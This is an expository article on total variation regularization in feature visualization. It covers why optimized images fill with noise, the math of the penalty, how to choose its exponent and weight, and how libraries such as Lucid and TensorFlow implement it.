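# Total variation regularization in feature visualization

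## Why optimized images fill with noise, and what total variation measures

Feature visualization is a group of methods for making images that show what a given part of a neural network responds to. Most of these networks are image classifiers, which pass an image's pixels through a stack of layers and output a score for each category. Each layer consists of channels. A channel is a learned pattern detector that runs at every position in the image, and a unit is that detector at a single position. Because the detectors are learned rather than written by hand, people have to work out what each channel detects after training. One way is to optimize an image to activate the channel.

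Without regularization, that procedure produces mostly noise. Total variation regularization, one of the older remedies, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi brought the penalty to neural networks from image processing, where it had been used since 1992 to remove noise from photographs.

### Gradient steps on an image

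Training a network changes its weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualization does the reverse. A network is differentiable with respect to its input, so software can compute, for every pixel, how much a small increase in brightness would raise or lower the activation of a chosen unit. Those numbers together form the gradient. Activation maximization starts from a random image, moves every pixel a little way along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

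$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ is a step size that the user picks by trial.

Inversion starts with a photograph $x_0$ and records its representation $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$, the list of numbers that some layer computes from it. It then uses the same machinery, again starting from random noise, to search for an image whose representation matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch as $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2/\|\Phi_0\|^2$. Layers discard information, so many images match about equally well. Different random starts lead to different images, and their differences show what information the layer discards.

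Both tasks have the form

$$\min_x \; \ell(x) + \lambda R(x).$$

The data term $\ell$ carries the task. For inversion it is the mismatch, and for activation maximization it is $-a(x)$, with a minus sign because the procedure minimizes. The regularizer $R$ scores how unlike a natural image $x$ is, by some simple standard, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put the two tasks into one such framework. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, write out the gradient step that follows from it:

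$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau\,(\nabla \ell + \lambda \nabla R),$$

with $\tau$ the step size. Every step therefore adds up two pushes on each pixel, one from the network and one from the regularizer. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the second.

### Where the noise comes from

Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet, without a regularizer. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like colored static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report the same for units inside a network, and add that careful tuning of the step size does not help. Long runs tend to bring out something of what the unit detects, but the noise dominates it.

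Inversion fails differently. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one photograph until its representation in an ordinary classifier nearly matched that of a second, unrelated photograph, but the result still looked like the first.

Optimized images fill with noise partly because a classifier learns only from photographs. Its training does not establish how it should respond to images unlike any photograph, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call networks essentially "unspecified" on such images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and almost every combination of their values is static. Some of that static very likely excites any given unit. This explains why meaningless images with high activation exist, but not why gradient steps so reliably produce fine-grained patterns, which change sharply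 from pixel to pixel.

Olah and colleagues trace the noise to the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution skips positions, for example by applying its filter only at every second one, and a pooling layer replaces each small block of values with a single value. Both operations create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during backpropagation. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) had explained the arithmetic a year earlier. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, neighboring placements overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel feeds two outputs and the pixels between feed only one. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over the outputs it feeds, so some pixels receive twice as many contributions as their neighbors. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many as others. A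 filter width divisible by the stride evens out the overlap, although learned weights can still produce similar patterns.

Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. It passes on only the largest value in each block, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the pixel that held that value. Average pooling would divide the gradient equally among all the pixels in the block.

Olah and colleagues also saw a close relation between the noise and adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies because of a faint added pattern. In the standard illustration, a network labels a school bus an ostrich after changes a person can hardly see. "We don't fully understand why these high frequency patterns form," they wrote, and they called strided convolutions and pooling only "an important part" of the explanation.

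Two later experiments bear on how much the architecture contributes to the noise. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studied heatmaps that mark which pixels matter to a classifier's decision, and these rest on the same kind of gradient. The paper traced the gradient back through the layers of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and measured the share of its power in high frequencies. That share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, while a copy with average pooling in place of max pooling diverged clearly from both. So the architecture puts high frequencies into the gradient even before training.

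Architecture cannot be the whole cause, however. Engstrom and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. The ordinary ones gave the usual unintelligible images. The others were trained adversarially, to classify each image correctly even after the worst small perturbation an attacker could add. Activation maximization on those networks produced recognizable objects without a regularizer. Engstrom and colleagues tested only the penultimate layer and did not examine the gradient's frequencies. Still, the two results fit together reasonably well: downsampling steers the optimization steps toward fine patterns, and ordinary training leaves a network that responds strongly to them.

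Adversarially trained networks are a special case. Retraining an existing network this way would produce a different network from the one someone wanted to inspect, so regularizers have stayed in use. *SALVE* (2025) maximizes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into separable components, and includes a total variation term to reduce pixel-level noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features of diffusion models, which generate images, and encounters the same noise. It applies the penalty to the compressed form of the image that the model works on, because that form keeps much of the image's two-dimensional layout.

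### Total variation of a continuous image

Think of a grayscale image as a function $u$ that gives a brightness at every point of a region $\Omega$. At each point the gradient $\nabla u$ points in the direction of steepest brightening, and its length is the steepness. (This is a gradient across the picture, not the network's gradient of the previous pages.) The total variation is the steepness summed over the whole image:

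$$TV(u) = \int_\Omega |\nabla u(x)|\,dx.$$

A sharp edge has no finite steepness, so the formula needs an extension. Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, give the standard one:

$$TV(u) = \sup\Big\{-\int_\Omega u\,\operatorname{div}\varphi\,dx \;:\; |\varphi(x)|\le 1\Big\},$$

where $\varphi$ runs over smooth fields of arrows, none longer than 1, that vanish near the border. If $u$ is smooth, integration by parts turns the integral into $\int \varphi\cdot\nabla u$. That is largest when every arrow points along $\nabla u$, and the first formula comes back. But the second never differentiates $u$, so it also works for images with jumps. For a white shape on a black ground it gives the length of the shape's outline.

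Rudin, Osher and Fatemi (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, introduced total variation to image processing. Given a noisy photograph $g$, they looked for an image $u$ that stays close to $g$ and has low total variation. Earlier methods had typically penalized the squared steepness, $\int|\nabla u|^2$, which gives linear equations that are easy to solve but blurs edges. The blurring occurs because the penalty grows without limit as an edge sharpens. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 over a width $w$, the slope is $1/w$ and the squared penalty is $(1/w)^2\cdot w = 1/w$. Total variation is $(1/w)\cdot w = 1$ at any width.

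Chambolle and colleagues solve a small case exactly. The data $g$ form a clean one-dimensional step, 0 on the left half of the unit interval and 1 on the right, and they minimize $\lambda\int|u'| + \int(u-g)^2$. When $\lambda$ is below ½, the solution equals $\lambda$ on the left and $1-\lambda$ on the right. The edge stays sharp and in the same place, and only its contrast shrinks. When $\lambda$ is ½ or more, the solution is a uniform gray.

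### Total variation on a pixel grid

Real images are grids, and differences between neighbors take the place of derivatives. Write $x_{i,j}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, with the horizontal difference $h = x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}$ and the vertical difference $v = x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}$. Differences that would reach past the border count as zero. Two versions are in common use:

$$TV_{\text{iso}} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{h^2+v^2}, \qquad TV_{\text{aniso}} = \sum_{i,j}\big(|h|+|v|\big).$$

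The first, isotropic form follows the continuous definition, in which an edge of a given length adds the same amount in every direction. In the second, anisotropic form, a long 45-degree edge counts as about √2 times its length. On a pixel grid, the isotropic form is only roughly independent of direction. Because it pairs each pixel with its right and lower neighbors, a diagonal edge between 0 and 1 adds √2 per row if it slopes one way and 2 per row if it slopes the other.

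Mahendran and Vedaldi generalized the isotropic form with an exponent β:

$$R_\beta(x) = \sum_{i,j}\big(h^2+v^2\big)^{\beta/2}.$$

For color images, Mahendran and Vedaldi sum the result over the channels. This is total variation when β = 1, but at β = 2 the square root disappears, leaving the old squared penalty. Much of the literature calls both "TV", though Mahendran and Vedaldi noted in their second paper that the name does not really fit β = 2.

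A few patterns are small enough to work by hand.

| Pattern | β = 1, isotropic | β = 1, anisotropic | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from 0 to 1 in one step, per row | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same edge in four equal steps, per row | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One pixel of height 1 on a flat field | 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 | 4 | 4 |
| Checkerboard of 0s and 1s, per interior pixel | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

The four-step edge has four differences of 0.25. Their sum is 1, and the sum of their squares is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The bright pixel affects three terms. Both differences have size 1 in its own term, and one difference has size 1 in each of the terms for its left and upper neighbors. The total is √2 + 1 + 1 in the isotropic form and 2 + 1 + 1 in the other two columns. On the checkerboard, every interior pixel differs by 1 from both its right and its lower neighbor.

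The penalty suppresses high-contrast noise because such noise has a much larger total variation over a whole image than an edge does. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a vertical edge between black and white has a penalty of 100. A full-contrast checkerboard of the same size has a penalty of about 14,000 in the isotropic form at β = 1 and 19,800 at β = 2, so either exponent will remove the checkerboard long before it removes the edge. The exponents differ in how they treat faint noise. If the checkerboard's contrast is reduced to 0.01, its penalty falls to about 141 at β = 1, which is still more than the edge's. At β = 2 it falls to about 2, because squaring makes small differences much smaller.

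The two exponents also differ in how they penalize edges, as the first two rows of the table show. At β = 1, the penalty for an edge depends on its height, not its sharpness, while at β = 2, spreading an edge over $n$ equal steps divides its penalty by $n$. For example, lowering the first 1 in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0.9 leaves the β = 1 penalty at 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so that penalty does not soften the edge. The same change lowers the β = 2 penalty from 1 to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so that penalty keeps softening the edge until the data term counteracts it. Lowering a lone bright pixel, however, reduces the penalty under either exponent.

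Setting β = 1 treats sharp and gradual changes equally, but it causes a numerical problem. As Baust and colleagues point out, the derivative of total variation divides by the steepness $|\nabla u|$, which is zero in flat regions. A common fix adds a small constant to the denominator.

### In what sense it is a prior

Papers on feature visualization often call total variation a "natural image prior". "Prior" is a term from Bayesian statistics, and it applies exactly in denoising. Suppose that clean images $u$ occur with probability proportional to $e^{-c\,TV(u)}$, for some constant $c$, and that the camera adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable clean image given the noisy image $g$ then minimizes $\tfrac12\|u-g\|^2 + \lambda\,TV(u)$. *Restoration of images corrupted with Gaussian noise* also derives the weight, $\lambda = c\sigma^2$.

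Activation maximization has no noisy observation and no $\sigma$, and a raw activation is not a probability, so $\lambda$ can't be determined in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues give a looser version of the argument. If the data term is the log of the probability that the network assigns to a class, each step follows the gradient of the sum of that term and $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the image's prior probability. Leaving out the regularizer then amounts to assuming a uniform $p(x)$, under which static is as likely as a photograph. On this reading, we should expect results like the bell pepper made of static.

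Total variation, though, captures very little of what makes an image look like a photograph. A uniform gray image gets the lowest possible score. The silhouette of a dog and an ink blot get the same score if they have the same outline length and contrast, and real fur is penalized just as noise is. Nguyen and colleagues observe that hand-designed regularizers of this type match only the local statistics of natural images. With them, optimizing an image for the "bell pepper" output no longer produces static, but it may still produce several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture instead of one whole pepper. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels can't show whether the network learned the shape of the whole vegetable or only its shiny green skin.

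## Choosing the exponent and the weight

The penalty has two parameters to set, the exponent β and the weight λ. Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2 in most of their work. They chose λ partly by eye, and their values differed a hundredfold between the first layers of a network and the last.

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a representation by minimizing

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_\alpha^\alpha \;+\; \lambda R_\beta(x).$$

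The first term is the mismatch between features, which lies between 0 and 1 near a good match. The image $x$ has a Euclidean norm of about 1, and σ, the average norm of natural images, scales it back up to the pixel values that the network takes as input. The second term, with α = 6, subtracts the mean from the pixel values and sums their sixth powers. Doubling a pixel's difference from the mean multiplies its contribution by 64, so this term keeps pixels within a normal range. It doesn't compare neighboring pixels, though, and noise of moderate contrast adds little to it, so the third term is there to suppress that noise.

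### Spikes at β = 1

With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi got images dotted with isolated spikes when they inverted the AlexNet layer just after the first max-pooling layer. They traced the spikes to subsampling. A subsampled representation constrains the image strongly at some positions and weakly in between, so the regularizer largely determines the image there.

Suppose the data term requires brightness $h$ at one pixel and does not depend on the pixels around it. A disc of height $h$ and radius $r$ on a flat background satisfies it. The total variation of the disc is its perimeter times its height, $2\pi r h$, or about $63h$ for a radius of 10 pixels. The penalty keeps falling as the disc shrinks to a single pixel, where the isotropic form gives $3.41h$. The data term stays as low as before because the required pixel still has brightness $h$. The image that satisfies the data term with the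 lowest penalty is therefore flat, with a spike at each constrained position.

With β = 1, the penalty does not favor softening a spike once it has formed. For example, if a pixel of height 1 sits on a field of zeros and its four neighbors are raised to 0.25, the four differences of 1 shrink to 0.75, but twelve new differences of 0.25 appear where the neighbors meet the field. In the anisotropic form, the penalty at β = 1 rises from 4 to 3 + 3 = 6. At β = 2 it falls from 4 to 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, so the spike spreads into a gentle mound.

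The same problem had come up in inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite an example from *A bi-level view of inpainting* (2014), in which Chen, Ranftl and Pock reconstructed a photograph from a random 10% of its pixels.

An exponent below 1 makes the spikes worse, even though it better matches the distribution of pixel differences in real photographs, which consist mostly of nearly flat areas with a few large jumps. At β = 0.5, a spike 100 times as high has only 10 times the penalty, and an edge in four equal steps has twice the penalty of the same edge in one jump. The penalty therefore pushes the optimizer to sharpen every change it can.

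### Why β = 2 is enough in practice

A cone shows how the exponent matters in two dimensions. If its height is $h$ and its radius is $R$, its slope is $h/R$ over an area of $\pi R^2$, so the penalty is

$$\left(\frac{h}{R}\right)^{\beta}\pi R^2 = \pi h^\beta R^{\,2-\beta}.$$

A narrower cone has a lower penalty when β is below 2, and a wider one does when β is above 2. At β = 2, the exponent Mahendran and Vedaldi used, the penalty does not depend on the radius.

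*Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) studies a problem of the same form as total variation regularization with exponent β. It estimates unknown values from a few known ones by penalizing the differences between neighboring points, raised to a power $p$. If the number of known points stays fixed while the number of unknown ones grows, the solution is "spiky" whenever $p$ is no larger than the dimension of the space. An image has two dimensions, so this range includes β = 2. *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) shows the effect in a simulation with two known points and 100,000 unknown ones on a square. At $p = 2$ the surface is almost constant, with a spike near each known point, and larger exponents make it smoother.

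Yet Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the spikes disappear at β = 2, probably because a network constrains an image at far more than two places. After AlexNet's first pooling layer, neighboring features sit 8 pixels apart. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) uses a random walk to analyze how densely the known points must lie to prevent spikes at $p = 2$. The value at an unknown point is roughly the average of the known values that a random walk starting there reaches first. If one pixel in 64 is known, the walk typically covers around 8 pixels, so each value is a local average. With only two known points, the walk wanders over the whole square before reaching either, and nearly every point gets the same value. The comparison is loose, since a feature depends on a patch of the image and does not fix one pixel. Features in deeper layers lie farther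 apart, so the margin against spikes should be smaller there.

Setting β = 2 removes the spikes, but in 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi described the resulting image as washed out. Their side-by-side comparison with β = 1 probably overstates this effect. In *deep goggle*, the code released for the paper, both images have the same weight on the penalty, and pixel values are measured in gray levels. A difference of 10 levels then adds 10 units at β = 1 but 100 units at β = 2, so the second image had a much stronger penalty as well as a different exponent. Its weight was also 100 times the one they chose for that layer elsewhere in the paper.

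In their second paper, a 2016 journal paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2 more fairly by rescaling the penalty to be about equally strong at each. Both 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but gave a blurrier image than 1. An exponent of 1.5 is therefore reasonable to try when β = 2 blurs too much.

The value of the sharper edges from β = 1 depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested how well different penalties could rebuild a photograph from 5% of its pixels, with the pixels optimized for each method. Lightly smoothed total variation did no better than a quadratic penalty, even with more computing time, although they had expected it to. A penalty on second derivatives, which uses a larger neighborhood around each pixel, beat both.

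### The quadratic penalty as a low-pass filter

Both papers remark that the quadratic penalty, β = 2, amounts to penalizing high frequencies. A short derivation shows by how much.

Let $X_{k,l}$ be the discrete Fourier coefficients of an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Each one measures how much the image contains of a wave with $k$ cycles from top to bottom and $l$ cycles from left to right. Shifting the image by one column multiplies $X_{k,l}$ by $e^{2\pi i l/W}$. The horizontal difference is the shifted image minus the original, so its coefficient is $(e^{2\pi i l/W}-1)X_{k,l}$. The squared size of the factor in front is $2-2\cos(2\pi l/W) = 4\sin^2(\pi l/W)$. Vertical differences work the same way, and Parseval's theorem turns the sum over pixels into a sum over waves:

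$$R_2(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,l}\Big(4\sin^2\frac{\pi k}{H}+4\sin^2\frac{\pi l}{W}\Big)\,|X_{k,l}|^2.$$

(The derivation treats the image as wrapping around at its borders. Without wrapping, cosine waves take the place of the Fourier waves and the result has the same shape.)

The bracket is the penalty per unit of energy in each wave. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, it is 0 for a flat color, about 0.0008 for a single wave across the whole width, 0.59 for stripes repeating every 8 pixels, 4 for stripes repeating every 2 pixels, and 8 for a checkerboard. At equal energy, the checkerboard's penalty is about 10,000 times that of the single wave.

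If $s$ is the bracketed term, one plain gradient step on the penalty, with step size τ, multiplies each coefficient by $1-2\tau\lambda s$. At τλ = 0.05, a single step leaves 20% of a checkerboard, 94% of the 8-pixel stripes and practically all of the broad wave. The penalty therefore acts as a low-pass filter, and fine detail survives only if the network's gradient restores it. The same factor limits the step size, because once τλ exceeds 1/8, each step amplifies the checkerboard noise it should remove.

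The formula also explains the washed-out edges. An edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies that line up at one place, but $|X_{k,l}|^2$ measures only each wave's strength. Scrambling the alignment would turn a photograph into shapeless texture but leave $R_2$ unchanged. The penalty at β = 2 therefore treats the high frequencies of an edge the same as those of noise.

A flat color has no penalty, which helps explain why many inversions from deep layers contained large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that the green itself came from the network, because the penalty treats all three color channels alike. The green remained when they weakened the penalty, and it also appeared in inversions of ten other photographs that had no green patches.

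### A starting value for the weight

The rule for the weight in the 2015 paper rests on a simple aim: for a normal-looking image, the penalty should be about as large as the data term, which means around 1. Let $B$ be a typical pixel value (128 when pixels run from −128 to 128), and let a typical difference between neighbors be a small fraction $a$ of it. After division by σ, that difference is $aB/\sigma$. Summing over $HW$ pixels gives a penalty of about $HW(aB/\sigma)^\beta$, and setting λ times this to 1 gives

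$$\lambda \approx \frac{\sigma^\beta}{HW\,(aB)^\beta}.$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested $a = 1\%$ as an example, but that value doesn't lead to the weights in their experiments. Comparing their code with the published weight of the pixel-range term implies a σ of about 27,000. For β = 2 and AlexNet's input of 227 by 227 pixels, the rule then gives λ ≈ 8,700, while the largest weight they used was 50. An $a$ of about 13% would give 50. Most neighboring pixels in a photograph may well differ by 1%, but at β = 2 the penalty averages squared differences, and a few strong edges dominate that average.

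The 2016 paper builds the scaling into the penalty itself:

$$\frac{1}{HW\,V^\beta}\sum_{i,j}\big(h^2+v^2\big)^{\beta/2}, \qquad V = \frac{B}{6.5},\quad B = 80.$$

Here $B$ is the typical length of a pixel's red-green-blue vector and $V$, about 12 gray levels, is a typical difference between neighbors. The fraction is then about 15%, close to what the earlier experiments imply, and a better starting value for the formula than 1%.

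A weight copied from someone else's code often fails because the right λ depends on the pixel range, the exponent and, in some code, the image size. Changing the pixel range from 0–255 to 0–1 divides the β = 2 penalty by 65,025, so λ has to grow by the same factor. With pixels in gray levels, going from β = 2 to β = 1 requires a weight about 12 times as large to keep the penalty on a typical difference unchanged. The plain penalty is a sum, so it also grows with the area of the image unless the code divides by $HW$.

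The 2016 paper's settings are also easy to misapply, because its objective has no λ. Instead, a constant $C$ multiplies the data term, so a large $C$ means *weak* regularization and $C = \infty$ means none. By the scaling above, the equivalent 2015 weight is roughly $94/C$ for β = 2 and AlexNet's image size. Mahendran and Vedaldi used four values of $C$, 300, 100, 20 and 1, which correspond to λ of about 0.3, 0.9, 5 and 90.

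### Different weights for different layers

To see how the weight affects inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 layers of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs not used to train it, at λ = 0.5, 5 and 50, with β fixed at 2. They measured error as the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs in the set.

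| Layer | Error at λ = 0.5 | Error at λ = 5 | Error at λ = 50 | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (layer 1) | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| relu2 (layer 6) | 12.9% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 0.5 |
| relu3 (layer 10) | 16.5% | 15.1% | 26.9% | 5 |
| relu4 (layer 12) | 13.8% | 14.0% | 23.9% | 5 |
| conv5 (layer 13) | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| fc6 (layer 16) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| fc8 (layer 20) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

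The first layer responds to fine detail, so smoothing the image quadruples the error. The last layer produces 1,000 category scores that retain little fine detail, so a hundredfold increase in the weight raises its error by only 3.2 percentage points. At relu3 the error falls slightly when λ rises from 0.5 to 5. A heavier penalty should not normally improve the match, so gradient descent was probably stopping short of the best available match at the lower weight.

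Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a weight λ of 0.5 for layers 1–6, 5 for layers 7–12 and 50 for layers 13–20. From conv5 onward, these weights don't give the smallest feature error. For fc8, the error is smallest at 0.5, but the resulting image barely resembles a photograph even though it matches the target features very well. Deep layers treat a huge range of images as equivalent, including noisy ones, and feature error measures only whether an image belongs to that range, not whether it is recognizable. Mahendran and Vedaldi could have tuned λ on the error automatically, but they chose it by eye because they wanted images that people could make sense of.

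The smoothness of a deep inversion comes from the total variation penalty, so it is not evidence that the layer stores a smooth picture. The noisy inversions produced at low weight reflect the network equally accurately, and they are better evidence of how many unnatural images it fails to distinguish from the original.

Another measure in the 2016 paper also fails to capture how natural a reconstruction looks. Mahendran and Vedaldi counted how often the network gave a reconstruction the same class label as the original photograph. With a suitable weight for each layer, the share was above 80% in most cases, and even odd-looking inversions from deep layers kept their label.

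By then they had also changed some of the weights. For AlexNet they used $C = 300$ up to relu3, 100 up to relu4, 20 up to relu5 and 1 for everything deeper. On the 2015 scale, the weight for relu3 had dropped from 5 to about 0.3, while the weight for fc8 had risen from 50 to about 90. The second method also used jitter, small random shifts of the image, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a sixteenfold change for one layer suggests that these weights are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Trying three or four values, each ten times the last, makes more sense than fine-tuning one.

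### Testing whether the images look natural

Since feature error could not settle the matter, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested naturalness in two other ways in their 2016 paper. The first test relied on the fact that in photographs, larger differences between neighboring pixels are rarer, with frequency falling roughly exponentially. They made a histogram of these differences for each of 100 photographs and for its inversions, then measured how much the two histograms overlapped. Weak regularization gave the best overlap for shallow layers, and stronger regularization did so for intermediate ones. For the deepest layers, the weight made little difference. This is a fairly weak test because the histogram measures the same quantity that the penalty controls. It also ignores where the differences occur, so a scrambled picture could score well.

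In the second test, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed inversions of 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers (mpool1, relu3, mpool5 and fc8) to thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research. They made each inversion with no regularization ($C = \infty$), weak regularization ($C = 100$) and strong regularization ($C = 1$). Participants saw two of these versions side by side for the same photograph and layer, and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Mahendran and Vedaldi randomized the order and discarded each person's first five votes as practice. At every layer, participants preferred at least some regularization to none, and for very deep layers they clearly preferred the strong setting.

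With so few people and one network, the study supports regularizing inversions at least a little, and deep layers more, but it doesn't establish a specific weight. It tested nothing between $C = 100$ and $C = 1$, a range in which the equivalent λ runs from about 1 to about 90. All the images used β = 2, so the votes can't help in choosing the exponent. Because $C$ multiplies the data term, changing it also changes the relative strength of the pixel-range term, so the votes can't isolate the effect of the smoothness penalty. Participants judged how easily they could understand an image, not whether they understood the layer correctly.

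The result also only partly applies to activation maximization. Inversion tries to match a photograph's features, and its data term has a minimum of zero. An activation has no such limit, and its scale varies between channels, so a weight that suits inversion may be far too weak or too strong for a single channel.

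## Applying the penalty in Lucid and other libraries

Output ranges differ so much between networks that Mahendran and Vedaldi could not find one constant to scale activations in all of them. For activation maximization, they therefore measured how strongly photographs activate each unit before weighing its activation against the penalty.

1. Choose the target, either a single unit or the average of a channel over all positions. Where possible, read its value before the ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero, because a unit stuck at zero passes no gradient back to the image.
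2. Run a set of photographs through the network, record the highest value $M$ that the target reaches, and divide the activation by $M$.
3. Fill the image with faint random noise around mid-gray.
4. Compute the total variation of the image, multiply it by λ and subtract it from the scaled activation.
5. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient of the result, clip them to the valid range, and repeat for a few hundred steps.
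6. Save the image and its activation at several points along the way.
7. Start again from the same noise with λ ten times higher and ten times lower, and compare.

### The 2016 settings

The 2016 paper gives values for nearly all of this. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimized

$$R_\alpha(x) + R_\beta(x) - C\,\frac{a(x)}{M\rho^2},$$

where $R_\alpha$ keeps pixels in range, $R_\beta$ is the total variation penalty, $M$ is the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs and $\rho$ is the width in pixels of the area that the unit responds to. They set $C = 1$, α = 6 and β = 2, and used these values at every layer, whereas their inversions needed a $C$ of up to 300. Each run started from random noise and took 300 steps, with jitter of about a quarter of the spacing between neighboring units. On the processors of the time, a run took from a few seconds for shallow layers to a few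 minutes for deep ones.

The paper's formulas are not quite consistent, which matters to anyone who reimplements them. Both penalties are averages over the image and come to about 1 for a normal-looking picture. For a unit in AlexNet's conv5 layer, $\rho$ is 163, so the activation term is only 1/26,569 at the unit's strongest response to any validation photograph. A flat gray image would then score better than the photograph that produced that response. The paper's step-size rule also assumes that the penalties are summed over pixels, not averaged. The published images therefore probably came from code that treats image area differently from the formulas.

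A simple way to restore the balance is to leave out $\rho^2$ and divide by $M$ alone, which brings all three terms to around 1. An optimizer such as Adam then adjusts the step size, dividing each pixel's step by the size of that pixel's recent gradients.

Even with rescaled activations, one setting did not suit every network equally. In the convolutional layers of VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier, the recipe produced more saturated colors than in the other networks, along with many tiny blobs. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed the colors to the network's lack of normalization layers and thought the blobs strongly excited its very small first filters. A user who sees such blobs could reasonably try a higher penalty weight.

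### Lucid's regularization notebook

Lucid is a TensorFlow library for feature visualization. One of its notebooks reproduces results from the article by Olah and colleagues, including an example with total variation. The target is channel 452 of mixed4b, a middle layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. The image has 64 by 64 raw pixels, and the notebook turns off all random transformations, Fourier coordinates and color decorrelation. It saves the image after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps, first without any penalty and then with three:

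```python
obj = objectives.channel("mixed4b_pre_relu", 452)
obj += -0.05 * objectives.L1(constant=.5)
obj += -0.25 * objectives.total_variation()
obj += -1.0 * objectives.blur_input_each_step()
```

The weights are negative because Lucid maximizes its objective, so a positive weight on total variation would reward noise. The L1 term penalizes each pixel's distance from 0.5, which is mid-gray on Lucid's scale of 0 to 1. The last term pulls the image toward a blurred copy of itself.

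All three penalties act at once, so the before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of total variation. The blur alone could account for much of the smoothness. According to the documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch adaptation of Lucid with the same blur objective, a weight of $-k$ replaces the image at each step with a mixture of $1-k$ parts original and $k$ parts blurred copy. At $k = 1$, only the blurred copy would remain. To see what total variation contributes, a user can rerun the cell twice, first with the L1 and blur weights set to zero, then with only the total variation weight set to zero.

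The notebook calls `total_variation()` without arguments, so the call does not show which formula Lucid uses. Lucid very likely passes the image to TensorFlow's built-in function, but anyone who wants to reuse the weight of 0.25 elsewhere should check the source code first.

Lucid's README says the library does not support TensorFlow 2 and describes it as research code whose volunteer maintainers cannot offer much technical help. Lucid is still useful as a worked example, but a PyTorch library is usually easier to set up for new work.

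### What other libraries compute

TensorFlow's *tf.image.total_variation* adds up the absolute differences between neighboring pixels, which is the anisotropic form with β = 1. It returns one number per image and does not divide by the image's size. The PyTorch library *visual* uses the same sum, but if it receives a batch of images, it computes the penalty only for the first and leaves the others unregularized.

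Lucent is a project independent of Lucid. Its documentation lists the blur objective but not total variation, so users have to write their own function and wrap it with `wrap_objective`. The penalty's sign is easy to get wrong because PyTorch optimizers minimize by default. Users can check it quickly by setting a very large weight. The image should turn almost flat, and if it fills with static, the sign is wrong.

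Xplique, another TensorFlow library, has a documentation chapter also called *Feature Visualization*. Its objective can include a general regularization term, but the chapter describes no total variation function and recommends optimizing in the frequency domain. At least one Keras library includes the penalty, with a default of β = 2 and a correction for image size.

These differences greatly change the size of the penalty. The table shows the penalty that five versions compute for the same image, a 224 by 224 pixel gray ramp whose brightness, on a scale of 0 to 1, increases by 0.002 per pixel both to the right and downward.

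| Version | Differences | Divided by image area? | Penalty for the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | absolute | no | 200 |
| visual | absolute | no | 200 |
| *SALVE* | isotropic, β = 1 | no | 141 |
| *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* | absolute | yes | 0.0040 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | squared, β = 2 | yes, and by $V^2$ | 0.0034 |

The largest value is almost 60,000 times the smallest.

### How image size changes the balance

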